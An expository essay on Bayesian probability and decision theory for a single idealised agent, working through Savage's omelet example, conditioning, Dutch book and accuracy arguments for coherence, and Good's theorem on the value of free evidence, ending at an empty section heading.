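# Bayesian Probability for a Single Idealised Agent, and the Problem of Logical Omniscience

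## What is a Bayesian agent, and what is a one-person decision problem?

Bayesian probability is a theory of how to believe and act under uncertainty. It describes an agent, usually an idealised person, who believes things to a degree rather than all or nothing, adjusts those degrees as evidence comes in, and picks the act with the best expected result. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on the subject dates from 1763. Philosophers use the theory as an account of rational belief, and economists and statisticians use it as an account of rational choice.

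The best-known modern version of Bayesian decision theory is in *The Foundations of Statistics* by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), first published in 1954. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, credited the book with making the theory respectable. Savage openly described his subject as "a highly idealized person". Part of the idealisation is that this person has already drawn every logical conclusion from what she knows, a property that philosophers call logical omniscience. No real reasoner has this property, and the problem of logical omniscience is the difficulty of saying what the theory requires of a reasoner who lacks it.

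### Credences and the rules they obey

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 in rain tomorrow is certain it will rain, someone with credence 0 is certain it won't, and someone with credence 0.5 thinks the two equally likely.

People also use the word "probability" in other ways. On the views Savage called objectivistic, a probability belongs to a repeatable process, such as tossing a penny, and the only evidence for its size comes from watching repetitions. On such a view it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that a particular egg is rotten, because the egg either is rotten or isn't. On the views he called necessary, a probability measures how far one set of propositions supports another as a matter of logic, so everyone with the same evidence should arrive at the same number. On Savage's own personalistic view,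 a probability measures one individual's confidence, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities.

Savage proposed finding out which of two things a person thinks more probable by watching the person make a choice. Suppose a man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox and is about to open them. We offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good, and we promise to swap both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. The promise to swap the eggs removes any other reason he might have to care which egg is good.

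The rules for credences are short. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, illustrates them with the roll of a die:

1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
2. The proposition that covers every possibility gets credence 1. For the die, this is the proposition that one of the six faces comes up.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two separate credences. Someone who gives each face 1/6 must therefore give 1/2 to an even number, since 2, 4 and 6 exclude one another.

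These are the axioms of probability, at least for a finite list of possibilities, and credences that obey them are called coherent. Bayesians have defended the axioms with arguments about betting losses, accuracy and consistent preference. It follows from the axioms that the credence that something is false is 1 minus the credence that it is true, and this rule is used constantly.

Weisberg also states the axioms for sentences instead of sets of possibilities. In that version the second rule looks stronger, because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth. It follows that an agent must give two logically equivalent sentences the same credence, however long the proof that they are equivalent. Weisberg uses Lois Lane to show where the sentence version helps. She can coherently think Superman is more likely to save the world today than Clark Kent is, because logic alone doesn't tell her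 that the two names belong to one man.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Credences alone do not determine what an agent should do. To model decisions, Savage used a scheme with three ingredients, which he introduced with an example about making an omelet. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a cook offers to finish the job. The cook must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, in this omelet or waste it. She can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away without inspecting it.

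Those are her acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice. There are two here, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. An outcome (Savage wrote "consequence") is what happens to the cook if she performs a given act in a given state. Formally, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and it can be written as a row in a table. Savage's table contained only the outcomes. The numbers in brackets are illustrative utilities, and the last column assumes that the cook has credence 0.2 that the egg is rotten.

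| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (6) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) | 4.8 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (5.5) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (4.5) | 5.3 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (4.8) | five-egg omelet (5) | 4.84 |

A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to measure it, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. We assign 0 to the worst outcome and 6 to the best, then ask the cook which gamble between those two she would find exactly as good as a certain five-egg omelet. If she names a gamble with a 5/6 chance of the six-egg omelet and a 1/6 chance of the worst outcome, the five-egg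 omelet has a utility of 5. By the same method, washing a saucer lowers utility by 0.5 and wasting a good egg lowers it by 0.2. The choice of 0 and 6 is arbitrary, like the zero and the degree of a thermometer, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the order of the acts.

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, with each state counting in proportion to its credence:

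EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

For the bowl this gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. For the saucer it gives 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3, and for throwing the egg away 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.84. The Bayesian cook therefore chooses the saucer, even though it is not the best act in either column. The bowl would be better if the egg is good, and throwing the egg away would be better if it is rotten. But she doesn't know which column she is in, and the saucer is within 0.5 of the best act in both.

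The answer depends on p, her credence that the egg is rotten. The bowl is worth 6 − 6p, the saucer 5.5 − p, and throwing the egg away 4.8 + 0.2p. The bowl is best when p is below 0.1, because the risk of ruin is then too small to justify the washing-up. The saucer is best when p is between 0.1 and 7/12 (about 0.58), and throwing the egg away is best when p is higher.

The cook might also be unsure what her acts would lead to. She might not know, for instance, whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage's remedy was to enlarge the list of states. There are now four, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Each act again has a definite outcome in every state, so the cook is uncertain only about which state is the true one.

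Savage thought the scheme was a crude description of how people behave, and he valued it mainly as a standard, a way "to police my own decisions for consistency". An agent meets this standard if her choices maximise expected utility, whether or not she calculates it.

### Conditioning on evidence

Suppose the cook puts the sixth egg in a glass of water before she decides. She believes that rotten eggs usually float and good ones usually sink. Before she looks, her credences are 0.18 that the egg is rotten and floats, 0.02 that it is rotten and sinks, 0.08 that it is good and floats, and 0.72 that it is good and sinks. These add up to 1, and the two rotten cases add up to 0.2, her initial credence that the egg is rotten.

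The egg sinks. What should she now believe? The Bayesian rule is conditioning, also called updating. On learning E, the agent replaces her credence in each proposition H with her earlier credence in H given E:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps that are easier to picture. The agent sets the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Here, the two cases in which the egg floats are set to zero. The remaining credences are 0.02 for rotten and 0.72 for good, a total of 0.74, so the new credence that the egg is rotten is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. Among the cases in which the egg sinks, good was 36 times as likely as rotten before the test and still is afterwards, because the evidence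 does not discriminate between possibilities that are both compatible with it.

A credence of 0.03 is well under 0.1, so the cook should now break the egg straight into the bowl. If the egg had floated, her credence that it was rotten would have risen to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. That is above 7/12, so the best choice would have been to throw it away.

The same arithmetic applies to scientific evidence, and it is simplest when a hypothesis H logically entails an experimental result E. "H and E" is then equivalent to H, so conditioning on E divides the credence in H by the earlier credence in E. The credence in H therefore rises more when E was less expected. For example, general relativity entails that the Sun bends passing starlight, which Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed during the eclipse of May 1919. Suppose a physicist had credence 0.3 in the theory before the observation. If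 her credence in the bending was already 0.9, observing it raises her credence in the theory to only 0.33. If it was 0.4, her credence in the theory rises to 0.75.

Conditioning determines how credences change but not where they start. An observer who has seen a hundred black ravens may become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on her prior, the credences she held before seeing the evidence. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, typically that credences be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. On either view, a hypothesis that starts with credence 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent observes, as Savage pointed out, because rescaling 0 still gives 0.

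### One cook and an egg

The omelet is a one-person decision problem. One agent chooses, and probabilities describe everything else. Other names for it are a single-player game and a game against nature, although "nature" in the second name is not really playing. The egg went bad some time ago, or it didn't. It neither knows nor responds to what the cook thinks, and a single number, her credence that it is rotten, sums up everything about its condition that matters to her choice. (Fitting a real situation into such a small table takes judgement, and the states have to be ones that her choice does not make more or less likely.)

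The problem changes if a grocer picks the sixth egg and passes off a bad one whenever he expects the cook to skip the saucer. To judge how likely the egg is to be rotten, she has to work out what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him. She can still write down a credence of 0.2, but she can no longer treat it as settled before she starts thinking about her own choice. Game theory studies problems of this kind. The original omelet problem is not one of them because the cook is the only agent.

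The setup also assumes that the agent's beliefs do not affect the world, which can be false even when nobody else is making a choice. For example, a patient may be more likely to recover if she is confident of recovering, so raising her credence also raises the chance she is trying to estimate. The egg's condition, however, is the same whether the agent's credence is 0.2 or 0.9.

The remaining assumption is that the reasoner sees every logical consequence of what she knows. It is easy to miss in the omelet example, where the only logic is some multiplication. Savage said explicitly that a person whose behaviour is logical, in his sense, cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a proof could settle. He also proposed to pretend that thinking takes the person no time or effort, while admitting that this is far from true in complicated situations.

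The supposition allows for empirical uncertainty but not for logical uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty comes from lacking an observation. The cook can't work out by reasoning whether the egg is rotten, but she can find out by breaking it into a saucer. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Someone who knows what pi is, for example, has all the information that fixes its ten-thousandth digit and lacks only the calculation. Savage listed the decimal expansion of pi among the things a person might be uncertain about, along with rotten eggs and yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago, but remarked that it was "a little anomalous" there, since anyone could know it in principle by thinking hard enough. Most people asked to bet on the digit without computing it would give each of the ten possibilities a credence of about 1/10, whereas Savage's ideal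 person would be able to state the digit on demand.

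## Why should a lone agent's credences obey the laws of probability?

Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in the proposition that it will rain tomorrow (A) and credence 0.30 that it won't. Her credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.05 rather than 1. Bayesians give three main reasons why this is a mistake and not just an unusual way of being confident: she is open to bets that together lose her money whether or not it rains, her credences are further from the truth than they need to be, and no one with reasonable preferences would choose as she does.

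### A sure loss

The betting argument goes back to a passing remark by Ramsey in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. It starts by linking belief to action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone with credence 0.75 in A should find it acceptable to pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true and nothing otherwise. By the same rule, our agent will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry.

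| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Dry ticket, bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She has paid $105 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $100. A set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences added up to less than 1, say 0.65 and 0.30, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $95, and she would have to pay out $100. This assumes that she considers the same price fair for buying and selling. Only credences that add up to 1 protect her from both Dutch books.

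The same method works for the other rules. Someone with credence 0.9 in a certainty will sell for $90 a ticket that is bound to cost her $100. In *Coherence*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms illustrates the addition rule with a bookie at a horse race. The bookie charges one ounce of gold for a contract that pays a pound if Stewball wins, and the same for one on Molly, but he values a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins at four ounces. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces and sell him the combined one for four. She keeps the two-ounce difference whichever horse wins, because if she owes a pound on the combined contract, she can pay it with the pound she collects on the winning horse's contract.

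None of this would favour coherence if coherent people could lose in the same way. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved that they can't, at least with a finite number of bets at their own prices. The reason is simple. Each bet at the agent's own price has an expected value of zero, so any finite set of them does too if her credences are coherent. An average of zero can't come from losses in every possible case. (David Lewis later extended the betting argument to conditioning.)

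"Whatever happens" means "in both columns of the table", so the argument requires a fixed list of possible worlds, here one with rain and one without. It also assumes that what she believes and bets doesn't affect what happens. Using her credence to set the ticket's price depends on this assumption. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if she finishes a race, and having money at stake would make her run harder. The ticket could then be worth more than $75 to her, even if her credence in finishing was 0.75 before she bought it. Skyrms excludes such cases by treating a bet as only a list of payoffs, one for each possible state, which can't influence the probabilities of the states.

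The obvious objection is that credences don't fix betting behaviour. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of rain and still reasonably refuse a cheap ticket that pays out if it rains. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, since losing both would leave him without the fare. An incoherent agent may also never meet a clever bookmaker. She might even meet one who reverses the trades and buys the tickets from her at $75 and $30, leaving her $5 better off.

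That last possibility is less of a problem than it looks. Someone with coherent credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would also sell at $75 and $30, since the first price is fair and the second is better than fair, and she would make the same $5. So incoherence exposes our agent to a sure loss without giving her any sure gain that a coherent person would have to turn down.

Ramsey has the better reply to the objection as a whole. On Skyrms's reading, the cunning bettor is only a dramatic device, and the agent's real fault is valuing the same thing at two prices. A rain ticket and a dry ticket together guarantee $100, but she values them at $105 when they are described separately and at $100 when they are described as a sum of money. This is a fault even if she never bets. To deal with cases like the bus fare, Skyrms measures payoffs in utility instead of dollars, so that the value of a package in each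 state is by definition the sum of the values of its parts. He compares the objection to concluding that arithmetic is wrong because a quart of water and a quart of alcohol don't make two quarts of fluid.

I think this reply succeeds, but it assumes that the agent uses her credences to value things, and that she does so by the standard expected-value rule. It also locates the fault in her valuations, so a philosopher who wants to know what is wrong with her beliefs about the weather may reasonably think the question is still open.

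### Closer to the truth in every world

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) looks for a fault in the beliefs themselves. He treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A guess is either right or wrong, but an estimate is judged by how close it is to the true value. For example, 3.27 can be a sensible estimate of how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats, even though it can't be exactly right.

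One way to measure closeness is squared error. We take the gap between each credence and the truth value, square it, and add up the results, so a lower score is better. We can then compare our agent's credences with a coherent pair nearby:

| Credences in A and not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.1525 | 0.75² + 0.70² = 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.15125 | 0.725² + 0.725² = 1.05125 |

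The coherent pair does better by 0.00125 whether or not it rains, so it is said to accuracy-dominate the first pair. The improvement is tiny, but the agent can see that it is available without knowing anything about the weather.

We can see why such a pair always exists by plotting the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-A on the vertical axis. The world where A is true is the point (1, 0), and the world where A is false is the point (0, 1). The coherent pairs are those that add up to 1, and they form the line segment between these two points. Our agent's pair, (0.75, 0.30), lies slightly off the segment, and the perpendicular from it meets the segment at (0.725, 0.275).

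Her point, the foot of the perpendicular, and either of the two worlds form a triangle with a right angle at the foot. The side from her point to the world is the hypotenuse, so it is longer than the side from the foot to the world. Squared error is the square of these distances, so the foot has the lower error in both worlds. The foot's credence in A is 0.725, halfway between her direct credence of 0.75 and the 0.70 suggested by her credence of 0.30 in not-A. If a point is already on the segment, no other point has lower error in both worlds, because any move that brings it closer to one end takes it further from the other.

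The same idea applies with more propositions, each of which adds a dimension to the graph. Each world is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. De Finetti proved that the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these points. These averages form a solid shape, called the convex hull, with the worlds at its corners. For any point outside the shape, the nearest point in the shape is closer to every corner than the outside point is.

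De Finetti and Savage used this geometry in a game for money, in which a miser gets a dollar for reporting some numbers and then repays part of it according to their squared error. In Joyce's example, reporting 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation costs her 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false, whereas reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost 9 or 49 cents. De Finetti and Savage could choose any penalty, since a miser wants to keep her money. But Joyce's penalty has to measure inaccuracy, because otherwise a person who cares about the truth would have no reason to minimise it.

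The argument fails completely if we add up the plain errors instead of the squared errors. With that measure, (0.75, 0.30) scores 0.55 if A is true and 1.45 if A is false, and (0.725, 0.275) scores the same. Every pair of credences between 0 and 1 has errors that add up to 2 across the two worlds, so no such pair can beat another in both.

Joyce replies that a reasonable measure of accuracy must meet six conditions, and his theorem covers every measure that does. One condition is that if two different sets of credences are equally accurate in some world, the set halfway between them must be more accurate there. Adding up the plain gaps between credences and truth values violates this condition. If A is true, the pairs (0.75, 0.30) and (0.70, 0.25) both score 0.55, and so does the pair halfway between. Another condition is that moving a credence closer to the truth, while leaving the others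 alone, always improves accuracy. This excludes a measure called calibration, which compares each credence with the proportion of truths among the propositions that receive it. Suppose two of four propositions are true. Someone who gives 1/2 to each is perfectly calibrated. If she instead gives 1 to both truths and 0.1 and 0 to the falsehoods, she is slightly miscalibrated, though every credence is closer to the truth than 1/2 was.

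Later versions of the argument instead require the measure to be a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, someone with credence 0.75 expects the best score by keeping that credence. Plain gaps also fail this test, because her expected error in A is 0.375 if she stays at 0.75 but only 0.25 if she becomes certain of A. Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, reports a theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends the dominance result to every continuous and strictly proper measure that is additive, meaning that the total is a sum of scores for the separate propositions. So the conclusion doesn't depend on squaring.

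The argument still depends on excluding some measures, and that exclusion needs careful justification. The calculation of 0.375 gives weight 0.75 to A and 0.25 to not-A, as a coherent person would. Joyce himself criticised an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz for applying expected accuracy to people whose credences are incoherent, since that assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. A defender of proper scoring rules can answer that their condition is more modest, because it requires only that someone with a coherent credence shouldn't expect a different credence to be more accurate. That seems reasonable to me, though someone who doubts that coherence matters has no obvious reason to accept the condition.

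The corners of the shape in this argument represent the listed possible worlds. The argument also assumes that changing a credence doesn't change which corner is the actual world. If lowering her credence in A from 0.75 to 0.725 turned A from true to false, her error would rise from 0.1525 to 1.05125, even though the new pair of credences has a lower error in each column of the table. The assumption holds for tomorrow's rain, which nobody's credence affects, but it can fail for propositions about things that belief does affect.

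### Credences from preferences

Savage started with preferences between acts and derived credences from them, rather than starting with credences and asking which ones are reasonable. His central idea is the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer one act to another on learning that an event happens, and would also prefer it on learning that the event doesn't happen, you should prefer it now. Savage's example, quoted in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), is a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and he would buy if he knew the Republican was, so he should buy without waiting to find out.

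The principle mentions what the businessman would do if he knew something, and Savage's scheme of acts, states and outcomes has no place for knowledge. He therefore left it informal and used it to motivate two axioms:

- **Separability.** If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to happen, it shouldn't matter what those shared outcomes are. Suppose one contract gives the businessman a trip to Rome if the Democrat wins, another gives him a trip to Paris, and neither gives him anything otherwise. If he prefers the Rome contract, he should still prefer it when both contracts also pay $1,000 if the Democrat loses.
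- **State-independence.** If he prefers Rome to Paris outright, he should also prefer Rome to Paris as the prize for any event that he doesn't treat as practically impossible.

There are four more axioms for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The person can rank all acts, without going round in circles. Which of two events he would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. He isn't indifferent between all outcomes. And the states divide so finely that altering the outcome on any one small piece never reverses a strict preference. (The omelet table, with its two states, is much too coarse for this. We would have to add something like a long series of coin tosses.)

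Savage's representation theorem is that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. There is exactly one coherent set of credences, and one utility scale apart from the choice of its zero and unit, such that he prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof first ranks events by the test of the brown and white eggs, so that the more probable event is the one he would rather bet on. Separability then provides the first step towards the addition rule. Suppose he would rather bet on B than on C, and D excludes both. A bet on "B or D" and a bet on "C or D" pay the same if D happens, so he must also prefer the bet on "B or D".

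That gives an order but no numbers. To get numbers, we can use ten tosses of a coin he considers fair, which have 1,024 equally probable sequences. Suppose he would rather bet that the sixth egg is rotten than that the tosses will produce one of 204 listed sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 205 than on the egg. His credence that the egg is rotten is then between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 0.2, and more tosses would narrow the range. Once he has probabilities, his choices between gambles fix the utilities, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Pawitan and Lee (2021) emphasise in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainty like ordinary probability, whether it concerns a coin or Donald Trump's re-election.

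Here the fixed set of worlds is the set of states, and the same credences must apply whichever act the businessman chooses. Suppose buying is worth 10 to him if the Republican wins and 1 if the Democrat wins, while not buying is worth 9 if the Republican wins and 0 if the Democrat wins. Buying is better whoever wins. But if the Republican would win unless his purchase swung the election to the Democrat, and it would, he gets 1 by buying and 9 by not buying. An agent whose beliefs, rather than purchases, swung the election would face the same kind of problem.

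The theorem is about choices, and it doesn't show that anyone has these numbers in their head. More seriously, the same choices fit other numbers. Savage's cook had credence 0.2 that the egg was rotten. Suppose instead that her credence was 0.5, but that she cared 1.6 times as much about every outcome if the egg was good and 0.4 times as much if it was rotten. The bowl would then be worth 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.8, as before. The saucer would still be worth 5.3 and throwing the egg away 4.84. She would make the same choices among these acts in either case, so we couldn't infer her credence from them.

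This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the uniqueness result applies only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's partial answer is to describe outcomes as "states of the person", which should include everything she cares about. If an omelet is less enjoyable when the egg turned out to be rotten, that belongs in the description of the outcome, and there is then no reason for its utility to vary with the state. But this is an assumption about what the cook cares about, which the axiom of state-independence doesn't establish. The axiom requires her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but it allows her to care about them more strongly in some states than in others.

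We can also keep the utilities fixed and change the decision rule. Suppose a cook has credence 0.04 that the egg is rotten and 0.64 that it is good, and weights each utility by the square root of her credence. Her weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so she makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility with credences 0.2 and 0.8, but her own credences don't add up to 1. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the theorem to show that credences must be coherent.

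The usual reply is that a credence is whatever plays this role in guiding action. Ramsey called the degree of a belief, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". On this view the second cook's credences are really 0.2 and 0.8, and we have merely recorded them on a strange scale. This is coherent, but it makes the connection between credence and choice true by definition. Joyce objected to a similar move by de Finetti, arguing that we can't define temperature as whatever thermometers measure, because we need a reason to think that thermometers measure something important and agree with one another. More modestly, Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. The analysis compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be convincing in some cases and not in others. On that reading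 the theorem needs no psychological assumptions, but it no longer binds everyone.

### Someone has to list the worlds

All three arguments use dominance: they compare two options world by world and reject one that is worse in every world. The agent with the two tickets would have been $5 better off in both worlds if she had refused them, and the coherent pair of credences is more accurate than hers in both. Savage's argument has dominance in its axioms. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for a person who can rank all acts consistently, separability and state-independence are each equivalent to a dominance condition.

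Whether an agent's credences are dominated depends on which worlds count as possible. Suppose we added a world in which A and not-A are both true. Our agent's two tickets would win her $95 there, so her loss would no longer be certain. On the graph, the new world is the point (1, 1). The line segment becomes a triangle with (0.75, 0.30) inside it, and no other pair of credences is closer to all three corners. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) generalises Joyce's argument to logics with other truth values. On Joyce's assumptions, credences should be weighted averages of the possible assignments of truth values, and these averages are ordinary probabilities only if the truth values are classical.

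Savage considered taking the world to be the entire history of the universe for every problem. He thought this too vague to work, and preferred small worlds made to fit the problem at hand. His worlds and Joyce's are all logically possible, whatever their size. This restriction seems harmless when the worlds are just rain and no rain, but in 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether it is fair to someone who hasn't yet worked out that two sentences contradict each other.

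## Does an agent that sees every consequence need to update at all?

The cook with the glass of water looked at the egg, changed her credences and then chose an act. If she sees every consequence of what she knows, she could instead have listed, before the egg touched the water, every plan for what to do if it sinks or floats. Such a plan is called a policy, and with three acts and two possible observations she has nine. Once she has picked the policy with the highest expected utility, she only has to watch the egg and carry out the matching act, and her credence that the egg is rotten can stay at 0.2.

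### Nine policies for one egg

As before, the cook starts with credences of 0.72 for good and sinking, 0.02 for rotten and sinking, 0.08 for good and floating, and 0.18 for rotten and floating. The bowl is worth 6 with a good egg and 0 with a rotten one. If her policy is to use the bowl when the egg sinks, that part adds 0.72 × 6 + 0.02 × 0 = 4.32 to the policy's expected utility. The other contributions are calculated the same way.

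| Act | Contribution if the egg sinks | Contribution if the egg floats |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 4.32 | 0.48 |
| Break into saucer | 4.05 | 1.25 |
| Throw away | 3.556 | 1.284 |

The expected utility of a policy is one number from the sinking column plus one from the floating column, so the best policy takes the largest number in each. Under that policy, the cook uses the bowl if the egg sinks and throws the egg away if it floats, for a total of 5.604. The cook had to reach the same choices by conditioning, because conditioning divides the sinking column by 0.74 and the floating column by 0.26, and dividing a column by a positive number doesn't change which entry is largest.

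The general formula is:

EU(policy) = the sum, over all observations E, of P(E) × the expected utility, given E, of the act that the policy assigns to E

Each term involves only one observation, so the agent can maximise the terms separately. Maximising a term is the same as conditioning on E and then choosing the best act. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) credits this argument to the philosopher P. M. Brown, who used it to defend conditioning. Suppose the cook planned to raise her credence only to 0.5 if the egg floats. She would then use the saucer, because 0.5 is below 7/12, and her policy would be worth 0.034 less.

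So in an ordinary one-person problem, a logically omniscient agent doesn't need to update, though she loses nothing by doing so. Updating reduces the work of deciding. A policy for twenty yes-or-no tests has to cover all 1,048,576 possible sequences of results, whereas an agent who updates only has to compare three acts given the results she gets. This doesn't help Savage's ideal person, for whom thinking takes no time or effort.

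Splitting the sum in this way depends on some conditions, which the omelet example meets. The cook faces each observation at most once, and her choice doesn't affect which observation she makes. The outcome depends on the egg and on what she does, not on what she would have done after an observation she never made. If she has several decisions to make in a row, she also has to remember what she has seen and done, which game theorists call perfect recall. With perfect recall, a plan is optimal exactly when the agent never reaches a point where another way of continuing looks better.

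### Why plan to condition?

Brown's argument assumes that the agent will use her credences to maximise expected utility. Two other well-known arguments for conditioning extend the betting and accuracy arguments for coherence to changes in credence.

The betting argument is due to David Lewis, and Paul Teller reported it in 1973. As Skyrms explains it, there are two ways to bet with the cook that the egg is rotten on condition that it floats. A bookmaker can agree a bet with her now that they will call off if the egg sinks, or he can keep his money in reserve and bet at her new price if the egg floats. Her present credences fix the price of the bet made now, at 0.18/0.26 or about 0.69 of the prize. Her rule for changing her credences fixes the later price. If the rule takes her to 0.5, a bookmaker who knows it can make three trades:

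1. Before the test, he sells her for $69 a ticket that pays $100 if the egg is rotten, and promises her money back if it sinks.
2. Also before the test, he sells her for $4.94 a ticket that pays $19 if the egg floats. Her credence that it floats is 0.26, so she considers the price fair.
3. If the egg floats, he buys back the $100 ticket for $50, which is now her price.

If the egg sinks, she gets her $69 back and is down $4.94. If it floats, she loses $19 on the $100 ticket and wins $19 on the other, so she is again down $4.94. A bookmaker can do this to anyone whose rule differs from conditioning, reversing the trades if her planned credence is above 0.69. But he needs to know the rule in advance, so he can't guarantee a profit from someone who has no rule and decides on the day. As with the rain tickets, Skyrms takes the loss to be a symptom of an underlying fault, which is being committed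 to two prices for the same conditional bet.

The accuracy argument comes from Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006). Suppose the cook must decide in advance how confident she will be, if the egg floats, that it is rotten. Call this credence x, and measure its inaccuracy by squared error. The expected error from this part of her plan is 0.18(1 − x)² + 0.08x². This is 0.118 if she keeps her credence at 0.2, and 0.065 if she changes it to 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.055, when x is 0.18/0.26, the credence that conditioning would give her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives the same result for any inaccuracy measure with a strong form of the property that defines a proper scoring rule.

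Greaves and Wallace's argument is weaker than Joyce's argument for coherence in one way, because it compares credences by their average accuracy rather than world by world. If the egg floats but is good, the cook who conditioned is further from the truth than one who stayed at 0.2. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* aims to close this gap with an argument like Joyce's.

All these arguments evaluate a plan for changing credences using the credences the agent has before the evidence arrives. They show that conditioning is part of the best policy in ordinary cases, but not that an agent should condition when doing so conflicts with the best policy.

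### Why free evidence is worth having

The glass of water raises the expected utility of the cook's best option from 5.3, for using the saucer, to 5.604. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, on Savage's theory, free evidence never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reports that Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

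The proof is short. Choosing without looking is the same as following a policy that assigns the same act to every observation. Compare the two values:

Choosing now = the largest value, over all acts, of the sum over E of P(E) × EU(act given E)

Looking first = the sum over E of P(E) × the largest value, over all acts, of EU(act given E)

For each observation E, the best act given E is at least as good, given E, as the act that is best now, so every term in the second sum is at least as large as the corresponding term for choosing now. Looking first is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever she observes, in which case the two values are equal.

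The most the cook could learn is whether the egg is good or rotten. She would then use the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten, which is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. The gain over 5.3 is 0.5, exactly the amount she loses by washing a saucer. Breaking the egg into a saucer already tells her whether it is good, so knowing beforehand only saves her the washing. The glass of water is less reliable but gives her 0.304 of that 0.5.

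The proof assumes more than the word "free" suggests, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion plainly false without those assumptions. First, looking must not change what any act leads to. If someone offers the cook a prize for guessing the egg's condition without testing it, testing it loses her the chance of the prize. She must also expect to condition on what she sees and then choose well. A cook who knows that she throws away every egg she has tested should not use the glass, because the test would lower her expected utility from 5.3 to 4.84.

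Good's proof also assumes that she becomes certain of the observation. Sometimes evidence is less definite, as in Richard Jeffrey's example of judging the colour of a cloth by candlelight. Jeffrey's rule lets an agent shift her credences among the possible colours without becoming certain of any, while her credences in other propositions, given each colour, stay the same. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents who follow this rule. But some philosophers think a rational person may have an imprecise credence, such as anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, and *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem fails for such people on the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

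### The absent-minded driver

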